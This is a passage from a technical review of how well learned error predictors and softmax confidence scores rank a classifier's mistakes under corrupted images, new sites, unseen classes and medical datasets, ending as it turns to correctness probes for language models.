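The corrupted version of CIFAR-10 has 750,000 images, made up of 75 copies of each of the 10,000 test photographs. Copies of the same photograph tend to be easy or hard together, so error bars should be computed by resampling photographs and keeping all the copies of each one together. The corrupted copies of any photographs used for tuning should also be left out of the test. FD-Shifts uses 1,000 of the test photographs for tuning, and its count of 750,000 corrupted images implies that the corrupted copies of those 1,000 stayed in. This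 probably matters little with so few settings to tune, but it could matter more for a predictor that trains on those photographs.

Tuning on a corruption can also give a false impression of robustness. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared how well many scores separate corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones. At severity 2, the best score was a distance between internal features, which was the only method trained on corruptions of that severity. Its advantage disappeared at severity 3.

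### Pooling the severities

It is tempting to put all the corrupted images together and compute one error AUROC, but this can make a useless ranking look good. Suppose the reserve's classifier labels 100 photographs taken in light fog (severity 1) and gets 90 right, then labels 100 taken in dense fog (severity 5) and gets 40 right. A score that measures only the fog gives 0.9 to every photograph in the first group and 0.3 to every photograph in the second. Within each group all the scores are tied, so the error AUROC is 0.5 at both severities. Pooling the groups creates new pairs:

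| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| severity 1 | severity 1 | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 (all tied) |
| severity 5 | severity 5 | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 (all tied) |
| severity 1 | severity 5 | 90 × 60 = 5,400 | 5,400 (right answer always higher) |
| severity 5 | severity 1 | 40 × 10 = 400 | 0 (wrong answer always higher) |

The contributions add up to 7,050 out of 9,100 pairs, so the pooled error AUROC is 0.77.

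Pooling can also hide a good ranking. A score could rank the answers perfectly within each group but be higher for every photograph in dense fog than for any in light fog. Its error AUROC would be 1 at each severity, but it would order only 3,700 of the 9,100 pooled pairs correctly, giving a pooled AUROC of 0.41.

The pooled figure is meaningful if the reserve receives equal numbers of photographs in light and dense fog, since rejecting everything in dense fog then lowers the error rate from 35% to 10%. But a fog detector could do that without any information about the classifier, and the pooled figure changes with the mix of light and dense fog. A tester who expects a particular mix can report the pooled figure as well. The figures for each severity show whether the predictor can pick out mistakes among equally damaged images. FD-Shifts averages the figures for the five severities, so detecting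 severity alone does not improve a predictor's result.

### Calibration and ranking as severity grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of confidence under shift. They found that the accuracy and calibration of a range of probabilistic deep-learning methods both got worse as the shift grew. A predicted probability of 0.9 therefore can't be interpreted the same way on a badly blurred image as on a clean one.

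This result is about calibration, although it is often taken to mean that confidence scores stop working on corrupted images. The study also did not test predictors trained on a classifier's errors. Later figures from Jaeger and colleagues show that ranking can hold up much better than calibration. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error of the maximum softmax probability (roughly, the average gap between the score and the share of answers that are right) rose from 0.03 on clean images to 0.16 on corrupted ones. Its error AUROC (the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) fell from 0.937 to 0.865.

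### Learned predictors on corrupted CIFAR images

FD-Shifts has the most direct evidence on learned predictors. The table shows its results for convolutional networks, with the results on corrupted images averaged over the five severities. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Error AUROC, clean | Error AUROC, corrupted | AURC, corrupted |
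|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 94.3% | 72.8% | 0.942 | 0.878 | 88.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.3% | 72.8% | 0.937 | 0.865 | 93.0 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | 94.5% | 75.0% | 0.941 | 0.866 | 81.4 |
| Deep Gamblers (reservation score) | 95.0% | 74.2% | 0.934 | 0.861 | 88.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 94.7% | 73.4% | 0.937 | 0.840 | 97.5 |

The first two rows can be compared fairly because their classifiers are equally accurate on clean images and equally accurate on corrupted ones. ConfidNet still ranks errors well on corrupted images. Its error AUROC falls by 0.064, compared with 0.072 for the simple score, so its lead grows from 0.005 to 0.013. On this test, ConfidNet therefore transfers in all three senses set out earlier. However, the lead is small, and Jaeger and colleagues report no measure of spread across their five training runs.

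DeVries and Taylor's confidence output, by contrast, narrowly has the best AURC of the 12 scores tested on the convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10, but the worst on corrupted CIFAR-10. Its error AUROC falls by 0.097, from level with the simple score to well below it. The error AUROC of Deep Gamblers' reservation score falls by 0.073, about as much as the simple score's. The reservation score matches ConfidNet's AURC only because its classifier is more accurate.

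On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet and the maximum softmax probability used different classifiers, so the results are harder to read:

| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Error AUROC, clean | Error AUROC, corrupted | AURC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 44.9% | 0.889 | 0.846 | 290 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 75.1% | 47.4% | 0.874 | 0.79 to 0.81 (from its rank) | 289 |
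| Predictive entropy | 73.3% | 44.9% | 0.874 | 0.819 | 308 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | 75.5% | 48.8% | 0.875 | 0.821 | 269 |
| Deep Gamblers (reservation score) | 75.2% | 47.5% | 0.821 | 0.771 | about 310 (from its rank) |
| DeVries and Taylor | 72.6% | 44.8% | 0.842 | 0.782 | 327 |

ConfidNet ranks errors better than the maximum softmax probability on corrupted images too, but its weaker classifier may have helped. Predictive entropy uses a classifier as accurate as ConfidNet's on both clean and corrupted images. ConfidNet still beats predictive entropy by 0.015 on clean images and 0.027 on corrupted ones, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from the weaker classifier. The other two learned predictors do worse than the simple scores on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

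### Why the benchmark still favours softmax

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that, overall, no method they tested beats the softmax baseline across the range of shifts. The way they made this comparison explains most of the apparent conflict with ConfidNet's results on corrupted images.

Their conclusion covers the whole benchmark, and a method that does well on corrupted CIFAR photographs can do badly elsewhere. ConfidNet, for example, does badly on wildlife camera photographs, even those from familiar sites. They also rank the methods by AURC rather than error AUROC. ConfidNet ranks first of the 12 scores on both corrupted CIFAR sets by error AUROC, but seventh on CIFAR-10 and eighth on CIFAR-100 by AURC.

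The "softmax baseline" also includes two scores, the ordinary maximum softmax probability and the version averaged over dropout. On corrupted CIFAR-10, ConfidNet beats the first (88.8 against 93.0) and loses to the second (81.4). As on clean CIFAR-100, the averaged version ranks errors slightly worse but comes with a more accurate classifier. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. With the approximation from Geifman and colleagues, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 41 at 72.8% accuracy and 34 at 75.0%. The additional accuracy therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap of 7.4 between the two methods. (The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over severities.)

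On these images too, dropout is the better choice for a team with enough compute. A team that has to keep its classifier's existing answers would do slightly better with ConfidNet than with the ordinary softmax score. Jaeger and colleagues also write that all three learned predictors fail to generalise to corruptions. That is fair for DeVries and Taylor's method but too strong for ConfidNet on CIFAR-10, unless ConfidNet is judged against the averaged softmax.

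Dropout doesn't help every classifier either. With the benchmark's vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10, the dropout-averaged maximum softmax probability had a worse AURC than the ordinary version (18.2 against 9.8) and lower accuracy (89.9% against 93.2%). The ordinary score's error AUROC fell only from 0.949 to 0.928 with the transformer. Replacing the convolutional network with the transformer improved results on corrupted images far more than any choice of score did. FD-Shifts can't show whether a learned predictor would still help with the transformer.

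### Steep slope loss on ImageNet

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* that learned error predictors face a harder problem on ImageNet than on CIFAR, whose photographs are tiny and have at most 100 classes. They froze a vision transformer that classified ImageNet photographs and trained a second transformer to predict whether each answer was right. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no question, the second network reached an error AUROC of only 0.516 on clean validation images. It predicted that nearly every answer was right, including 99.98% of the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues blame the imbalance in the training data, where right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, and the difficulty of telling the two apart on such varied images.

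Their remedy is a loss that makes it expensive to trust a wrong answer. The predictor outputs a number *z*, which should be positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The loss is

exp(−α⁺ · z/(1 + |z|)) − exp(−α⁺) for a right answer

exp(α⁻ · z/(1 + |z|)) − exp(−α⁻) for a wrong answer

The signs follow the paper's description of the loss because the printed formula appears to have them reversed. The fraction z/(1 + |z|) lies between −1 and 1, so each part of the loss has a maximum, set by the constants α⁺ and α⁻. For the transformer, Luo and colleagues chose α⁺ = 1 and α⁻ = 3. Marking a right answer as wrong then adds at most 2.35 to the loss, while marking a wrong answer as right adds up to 20, so the predictor can no longer get a low loss by marking every answer as right.

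The next table shows the error AUROC for three training losses. The second loss is the squared difference between the predictor's output and the true-class probability, as in ConfidNet. The stylised images are ImageNet photographs redrawn by a style-transfer program, which changes their textures but keeps the objects.

| | Clean | Defocus blur, severity 5 | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 83.9% | 31.8% | 15.9% |
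| Cross-entropy | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.491 |
| True-class probability | 0.601 | 0.543 | 0.573 |
| Steep slope | 0.737 | 0.643 | 0.677 |

The predictor trained with the steep slope loss is better in every column, and under blur it also keeps more of its error AUROC advantage over chance. It loses 39% of that advantage, while the predictor trained on true-class probability loses 58%. The raw drop is larger for the steep slope loss, at 0.094 against 0.059, but comparing raw drops is misleading because the true-class probability predictor starts at 0.601, only 0.101 above chance.

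The last two columns also show that the classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a predictor ranks its errors. The classifier is right half as often on stylised images as on blurred ones, yet both predictors that had learned something rank its errors better on the stylised images.

The main weakness of these results is that the ImageNet comparison leaves out the maximum softmax probability, so the 0.643 on blurred images may be no better than the classifier's own output. Luo and colleagues do include that baseline on clean CIFAR-10, where it reached 0.915, compared with 0.921 for the true-class probability loss and 0.922 for the steep slope loss. Switching from the true-class probability loss to the steep slope loss therefore made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, although it made a large one on ImageNet.

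### Results by severity

Mucsányi and colleagues tracked the scores of 19 methods across all five corruption severities on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Two of the methods are learned error predictors, each an additional output on the classifier. *Loss prediction* estimates the classifier's loss on an image, and *correctness prediction* estimates the probability that the classifier's top class is correct. On clean ImageNet photographs, most of the 19 methods had an error AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier's.

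On corrupted ImageNet photographs, error AUROC stayed almost constant from the mildest severity to the worst, while accuracy fell from 78.5% on clean images to below 25%. On CIFAR-10, error AUROC fell together with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues plot these curves for Monte Carlo dropout but describe them as typical of every method except the feature distance mentioned above, so the description covers the two learned predictors. This suggests that the learned predictors still work on corrupted images, but the description is too coarse to show whether their error AUROC falls slightly more or slightly less than that of the simple score.

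Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the scores hold up on ImageNet because its training photographs cover a wide range of natural images. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks, and the ImageNet network had been trained before the experiment began. A change in the kinds of errors may also contribute. Severe corruption makes many borderline images almost impossible to classify, and mistakes on those images may be easier to detect. The error AUROC could then stay level even if the score got worse at catching subtle mistakes. A tester can check for this by following the same photographs across severities, since every corrupted image has a clean original.

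Results on CIFAR-10 are a weak guide to results on ImageNet. On nine of the 13 tasks that Mucsányi and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the methods' order on the two datasets was 0.5 or less. We should therefore be less confident that ConfidNet's small lead on corrupted CIFAR photographs would reappear on larger ones.

Even when error AUROC stays constant, the accepted answers can become less accurate as corruption gets more severe. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones at every severity. When the classifier is right 78.5% of the time, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. When it is right 25% of the time, 43% of them are wrong, because the classifier makes far more mistakes and the threshold still accepts a fifth of them.

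### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on corrupted images has focused on scores that supplement the softmax output without training a network on errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, test the idea that a classifier's answer is suspect if it changes when the image changes slightly. They alter each image in six mild ways, including a small rotation and some noise, and record how often the classifier keeps its answer and how much its confidence changes.

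On clean images, this consistency score ranked errors less well than the maximum softmax probability did in every classifier family. For frozen convolutional networks, its error AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much compute. Kalita and Singh explain the result with the *margin*, the gap between the two highest raw class scores. They prove that an alteration can change the answer only if the margin is at most √2 times the overall size of the change in the class scores. For example, if the top two scores are 5 and 3, the smallest change that makes them tie lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1. Answers that flip easily therefore mostly have small margins, and the softmax output already contains the margin. Among answers with the same margin, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

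The consistency score outperformed the margin on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and the gain was larger where the classifier was more overconfident. But the gain did not transfer to families of shift absent from training. An average over all 15 corruptions can hide this kind of failure, so testers should hold out whole families, for example by developing the predictor on noise and testing it on blur and weather.

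Shin and Kim found that their training-free addition to the softmax score helped less on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts, which suggests that the softmax score leaves less room for improvement on synthetic corruptions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the three learned methods from FD-Shifts, but took their shifted images from other datasets rather than the corruption sets.

Learned error predictors are largely missing from the newest evidence on corruption. The clearest direct comparison still comes from FD-Shifts (2022), and it uses small convolutional networks and small images. No study yet seems to have compared a learned predictor with the maximum softmax probability on the same modern classifier and reported results separately for each corruption severity.

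## Testing on new sites, subclasses and unseen classes

Adding artificial fog to a photograph of a deer leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but a new camera site changes the background, the light and the mix of animals together. Changes that occur without anyone adding them, like those at a new site, are called natural shifts. To test an error predictor on a natural shift, testers have to keep some real images out of training, and their choice of images determines what the test measures.

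### How to build a natural shift

The simplest way is to hold out a source. If each image comes with a record of the hospital or camera that produced it, the tester can train the base model and the error predictor on some sources and test them on another. Two of the FD-Shifts datasets do this. In CAMELYON-17 (Camelyon), the classifier labels patches of tissue slides as tumour or normal, and the shifted test set has 85,054 patches from a new hospital. The shifted test set in iWildCam has 42,791 photographs from new camera sites. Both datasets also include test images from familiar sources, which the tester needs for comparison.

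A tester can also hold out subclasses. BREEDS-Entity-13 sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad classes and uses different subclasses for training and testing. For the subclass shift on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues dropped one of the two broad vehicle classes because the two overlap in meaning, so a sensible prediction could have been counted as an error.

A held-out subclass is new to a classifier only if it was also absent from the pretraining data. The vision transformer in FD-Shifts was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the BREEDS photographs, so its pretraining data probably included the "new" subclasses. This may partly explain why it classified 75.9% of their images correctly, compared with 63.6% for the convolutional network.

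The third option is to hold out whole classes. For the house numbers and iWildCam, Jaeger and colleagues removed a random 40% of the classes and drew a new selection for each of five training runs, so that the result didn't depend on a single selection. They also took images of unseen classes from other datasets.

Natural shifts are harder to interpret than corruptions because a corrupted image has a clean original with the same label, while a photograph from a new site has no such counterpart. The new site may have more of the animals that are easy to recognise, which would raise error AUROC for reasons unrelated to transfer. Kalita and Singh found a related problem with retinal scans, where the official training and test sets contained different proportions of each disease. Correcting the classifier for this removed about 40% of the gap between its accuracy and its average consistency score.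 A tester can check for such effects by weighting the shifted images to match the class proportions of the familiar test set and computing error AUROC again.

The mistakes may also be of a different kind. Blur removes detail, which often makes a classifier less confident, but a skin lesion of an unfamiliar type can be sharp and still look like a typical example of the wrong class. In FD-Shifts, the convolutional networks were about equally accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (72.8%) and on patches from the new hospital (73.9%), but the error AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.865 on the first and 0.712 on the second. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this only suggests that the kind of mistake matters. It does show that a score can rank errors much worse on one shift than on another, even when the classifier is about equally accurate on both.

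### Three natural shifts with different results

The table compares ConfidNet with the maximum softmax probability on three natural shifts, using the convolutional networks in FD-Shifts.

| Test images | Accuracy (ConfidNet's classifier) | Accuracy (simple score's classifier) | Error AUROC, ConfidNet | Error AUROC, simple score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, familiar hospitals | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0.956 | 0.892 |
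| Camelyon, new hospital | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| BREEDS, familiar subclasses | 92.7% | 92.7% | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 63.6% | 63.6% | 0.779 | 0.780 |
| iWildCam, familiar cameras | 76.0% | 76.2% | 0.708 | 0.891 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 70.0% | 73.2% | 0.779 | 0.903 |

On Camelyon, ConfidNet's error AUROC falls by 0.220, compared with 0.180 for the simple score, so its lead shrinks from 0.064 to 0.024. Both lose almost the same share of their advantage over chance, 48% and 46% respectively. The accuracies match, so the gap comes from ranking. ConfidNet also has the best AURC of all 12 scores at the new hospital, which is hard to reconcile with Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion that all three learned predictors fail to generalise to subclass shifts. However, the published figures are plain averages over Camelyon's highly variable runs, so the remaining lead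 could be noise.

The other two learned predictors do much worse at the new hospital. The error AUROC of DeVries and Taylor's confidence output falls from 0.837 to 0.631, and that of Deep Gamblers' reservation score falls from 0.926 to 0.656. The reservation score has the best AURC of the 12 scores at the familiar hospitals but ranks tenth at the new one, partly because its classifier's accuracy drops from 96.3% to 69.5%. Camelyon may also be an unfair test of Deep Gamblers, because the lowest payoff Jaeger and colleagues tried was 2.2, above Liu and colleagues' limit of 2 for a task with two classes.

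Dropout averaging, the better choice on the CIFAR datasets, didn't help at the new hospital either. It improved the convolutional network's AURC at the familiar hospitals from 0.010 to 0.007 but worsened it at the new one from 0.143 to 0.151. The dropout version of the vision transformer classified only 60.5% of the new hospital's patches correctly, against 83.4% for the ordinary version, and its error AUROC was 0.644 against 0.786. The two transformers also had different learning rates, so dropout may not be the only cause.

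On BREEDS, ConfidNet and the simple score perform equally well both before and after the shift. ConfidNet therefore transfers as well as the simple score, but there is no reason to train it. Results are similar for the subclass shift on CIFAR-100, where ConfidNet reaches an error AUROC of 0.784 and predictive entropy reaches 0.779, with equally accurate classifiers. Jaeger and colleagues had no unshifted test images for these classifiers, so we can't tell how much the shift worsened either score.

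On iWildCam, ConfidNet ranks errors less well than the simple score on the new cameras (0.779 against 0.903), but this is not a failure of transfer. ConfidNet was already far behind on the familiar cameras, which a test on only the new cameras would not show. Both scores rank errors better on the new cameras, and ConfidNet improves more.

The two classifiers differ here because Jaeger and colleagues used dropout in training only for the one with ConfidNet, but this explains little of the gap. In their experiment on rounding, they also tested the maximum softmax probability on a classifier with 76.0% accuracy on the familiar cameras, apparently the one trained with dropout. The maximum softmax probability had an error AUROC of 0.875 there, so ConfidNet would still trail by about 0.17. Short training may be one reason. ConfidNet's extra layers had only five rounds of training and three of fine-tuning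 on iWildCam, compared with 200 and 20 on BREEDS. They had even fewer on Camelyon, where ConfidNet did well, but Camelyon has more than twice as many training images as iWildCam and a simpler task.

### Unseen classes

For unseen classes, error AUROC is the chance that a correctly classified image from a seen class scores higher than an image from an unseen class. The table also includes the maximum logit. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

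| Training data | Unseen images | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | held-out classes | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.828 |
| House numbers | held-out digits | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.880 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.865 | 0.907 | 0.748 | 0.884 | 0.879 |
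| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.914 | 0.891 | 0.804 | 0.843 | 0.939 |

No learned predictor is reliably better than the simple scores. DeVries and Taylor's method has the highest value in the table when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and the unseen images are house numbers. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, it has the lowest value on the same house numbers, so a researcher who had tested only the CIFAR-10 classifier would have reported a clear success.

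ConfidNet's largest lead over the maximum softmax probability was on TinyImageNet, where it scored 0.914 against 0.843. Most of that lead disappears when ConfidNet is compared with predictive entropy, which scored 0.910 on a classifier trained with dropout, as ConfidNet's was.

The maximum logit is often the best choice for images from unrelated datasets, but it is weaker on ordinary mistakes. On the familiar iWildCam cameras, its error AUROC is 0.823, compared with 0.891 for the maximum softmax probability. A team that expects both ordinary mistakes and unseen classes should therefore test for each separately.

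AURC is easy to misread in these tests because it depends strongly on the number of unseen images. The CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 8,500 familiar images right, and the house numbers add 26,032 images that it cannot get right, so only 24.6% of its answers are right. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.41, by the approximation from Geifman and colleagues. ConfidNet's 0.427 and the simple score's 0.429 are therefore both close to the best possible result, even though they are far higher than the values of about 0.005 on familiar images.

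### Evidence from medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores, including ConfidNet, on six medical datasets without deliberately adding any shift. The images included colon tissue, retinal photographs, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. The study kept the network design and the use of dropout in training the same for all scores and measured ranking with error AUROC. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline. Error AUROC was over 0.75 on all the datasets, well above chance, but the scores still missed many errors when the threshold was set to reject 20% of the correct answers.

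One of the six datasets contained a shift, because its training and test images of colon tissue came from different clinical centres. Bernhardt and colleagues nonetheless describe their study as in-domain. The source of the images in an official test set is worth checking before calling the results in-distribution.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended the approach of FD-Shifts to four medical tasks and built the shifts from records of where each image came from and what it showed:

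- For chest X-rays, they pooled three public collections, kept the classes common to all three, and held out one of two collections in turn.
- For skin lesions, which the classifier labels benign or malignant, they held out either of two clinics, the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York or the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. In a separate test they held out two lesion types, one benign (keratosis-like) and one malignant (actinic keratosis).
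- For fluorescence microscopy of cells, they held out 10 of the 51 batches in which the images had been taken.
- For lung nodules in CT scans, also labelled benign or malignant, they held out nodules with spiky edges or nodules with low texture ratings.

They also corrupted the familiar images of each task with brightness changes, motion blur, elastic distortion and noise. The next table gives AURC as a percentage, averaged over three training runs. Lower is better. If a task has several shifts of the same kind, the table shows their average.

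| Task and test images | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor | Maximum softmax probability | Softmax averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Chest X-rays, corrupted | 18.5 | 26.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Chest X-rays, new collection | 22.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
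| Skin lesions, corrupted | 0.979 | 1.46 | 1.08 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Skin lesions, new clinic | 0.806 | 1.32 | 0.882 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Skin lesions, new types | 51.1 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy, familiar | 21.9 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Cell microscopy, corrupted | 63.7 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 61.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Lung nodules, familiar | 5.77 | 4.94 | 4.99 | 6.69 | 5.80 |
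| Lung nodules, corrupted | 7.50 | 8.95 | 9.41 | 8.18 | 7.13 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 15.7 | 15.0 | 20.2 | 12.1 | 11.5 |

The lung nodule results come closest to showing a learned rule that works only on familiar data. All three learned predictors beat the maximum softmax probability on familiar nodules but lose to it on new types of nodule. ConfidNet still beats it on corrupted scans (7.50 against 8.18, where lower is better), so testing only on corrupted scans would not have revealed ConfidNet's failure on new nodule types (15.7 against 12.1).

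On cell microscopy, as on iWildCam, ConfidNet is worse than the simple score even before the shift. But here the shift greatly widens the gap, from 8.6 points on familiar images to 29.5 on new batches. Deep Gamblers' reservation score is better than the simple score on familiar images but worse on new batches.

Across all four tasks, ConfidNet beats the maximum softmax probability in two of the four familiar tests, two of the four corrupted tests and one of the five natural shifts. The one win is on chest X-rays, by 0.3 points. The dropout average is the best score overall, as Bungert and colleagues conclude, and is worse than the ordinary softmax score only on corrupted microscopy images. (On skin lesions, the two scores have identical results in every test, which suggests that dropout had no effect there.)

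Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's method both beat the simple score on new types of skin lesion, but none of the scores in the table would make the classifier safe to use on these lesions. Even an AURC of 45.5% means that, averaged over all coverages, almost half of the accepted answers are wrong.

### Checking accuracy before blaming the ranking

Because AURC also depends on accuracy, the medical results for Deep Gamblers and for DeVries and Taylor's method don't by themselves show how well either one ranks errors. A tester would first have to compare their classifiers' accuracies.

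For ConfidNet, the comparison is probably closer to a pure test of ranking, because Bungert and colleagues trained every model with dropout and the mismatch found in FD-Shifts should not arise. If ConfidNet and the simple score did use the same classifier, it was wrong on at most about 69% of the images in the new microscopy batches. With a higher error rate, even a perfect ranking could not reach the simple score's AURC of 32.4%. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, so it would score at most about 69%. ConfidNet's 61.9% is only slightly better than that upper limit, and if the classifier was wrong on less than 61.9% of the images, ConfidNet ranked them worse than chance.

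### Variation between sites

The averages in the medical table hide large differences between shifts of the same kind. DeVries and Taylor's method beat every other score when Bungert and colleagues held out the New York clinic's skin images, but it fell behind when they held out the Barcelona clinic's. Its average over the two clinics is slightly worse than the simple score's (0.882 against 0.799), which obscures both its lead in New York and its larger deficit in Barcelona.

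Bungert and colleagues found similar reversals among corruptions and lesion types. On chest X-rays, averaging over dropout made results worse on darkened images and better on brightened ones. On lung nodules, the Deep Gamblers score averaged over dropout was the best method for nodules with spiky edges and for changes in brightness, but it was the worst on noise and trailed on nodules with low texture ratings. They suggest that making a score more reliable on one kind of image may make it less reliable on another.

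The direction of miscalibration can also change between sites. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) tested three types of tumour-outlining model on two outside collections of liver scans. Two of the three types were overconfident on one collection and underconfident on the other. Lowering all their confidence values to correct for the first collection would have made their calibration worse on the second.

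A newer benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts* (Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues, 2026), compared confidence scores on medical images. According to Kalita and Singh's summary, it found that no single score was best in every setting. Its code, which the GitHub user pstnmz published as *FailCatcher*, covers datasets from MedMNIST, which supplied three of Bernhardt and colleagues' six datasets, and adds external test sets. The three medical comparisons thus agree that no score is best in every setting, even though Bernhardt and colleagues measured error AUROC and Bungert and colleagues measured AURC.

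### One held-out site or several

Suppose the reserve holds out five camera sites, trains the classifier and the error predictor on the rest, and gets these invented values of error AUROC:

| Held-out site | Error predictor | Maximum softmax probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.81 | +0.02 |
| E | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.01 |

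The staff would have concluded that the predictor was clearly better if they had held out only site A, and clearly worse if they had held out only site C. Over all five sites, the differences average +0.006 with a standard deviation of about 0.036, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of roughly −0.04 to +0.05. The staff can't say which score will be better at the next site.

More photographs from site A would have made the estimate for that site more precise, but they would not have shown how much sites differ. Similarly, the 85,054 patches from Camelyon's new hospital amount to one observation of what happens when a classifier moves to a new hospital. The number of images can also overstate how much a tester knows about a single site. For example, Bungert and colleagues use five slices from each lung nodule, so error bars on their data should come from resampling whole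 nodules.

Holding out several sites from the same training run is best, because every site is then tested with the same base model. If there are too few sites for that, the tester can hold out one at a time and retrain everything. The base model then differs between sites, but the comparison is still fair as long as both scores use the same model at each site. The training sets overlap heavily, so a confidence interval from these results is only approximate.

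A clear loss at one held-out site is enough to show that a predictor can fail on a realistic shift, as the three learned predictors did on new types of lung nodule. A win there is weak evidence about other sites, because a predictor that is better at only half of all sites would still win at one site half of the time. It would win at all of five independent sites only about 3% of the time.

A hospital that plans to use the system only on its own patients needs labelled images from its own scanners more than results from five other hospitals. A company selling the system to many hospitals should report the difference at each site, including the worst, because a good average doesn't help a hospital with results like site C's.

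## Testing language-model predictors on new datasets and tasks

An image classifier picks a class from a fixed list, so checking its answer only requires comparing it with the label. A language model can phrase a right answer in many ways, and a long answer can be partly right. Testing an error predictor on generated text therefore requires a rule for marking answers, and different rules can lead to different conclusions about whether the predictor transfers.

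### Labelling generated answers

*Exact match* counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer, so "the Pacific" is wrong if the reference says "Pacific Ocean". *ROUGE-L* measures how many words the answer and the reference share in the same order. *AlignScore* uses a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and gives a score between 0 and 1. A large language model can also grade answers. Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 for this and let it give partial marks.

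To check these methods, one of the researchers chose the better answer in each of a set of pairs without seeing any marks. The table shows the share of pairs on which each method agreed with the researcher's choice minus the share on which it disagreed, so 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. SciQ consists of science questions and TriviaQA of trivia questions, while XSum asks for short summaries of news articles.

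| Dataset | Exact match | ROUGE-L | AlignScore | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| XSum | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Every method except exact match works well for short answers, but none is reliable for summaries. The check used only 50 pairs per dataset and one person's judgments, and the 95% interval for AlignScore on XSum runs from 0.04 to 0.56. AlignScore still matters here because Stacey and colleagues used it for their main results.

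### Training a probe

The usual recipe for a probe has four steps:

1. Give the language model a set of training questions and save its answers.
2. Save the activations of one layer while the model writes each answer, and average them over the answer. This gives one list of numbers per answer.
3. Mark each answer.
4. Train a small network to predict the mark from the list of numbers.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use an even simpler probe, which reads the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. They average the activations for all the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and do the same for those it got wrong. If **w** is the first average minus the second, and **m** is the point halfway between them, a new question with activations **h** gets the score

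(**h** − **m**) · **w** ÷ |**w**|

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then **w** is (3, 4), its length is 5, and **m** is (2.5, 3). A question with activations (3.5, 4) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 1.4. The score is positive, so the question falls on the side of the right answers.

### Earlier findings

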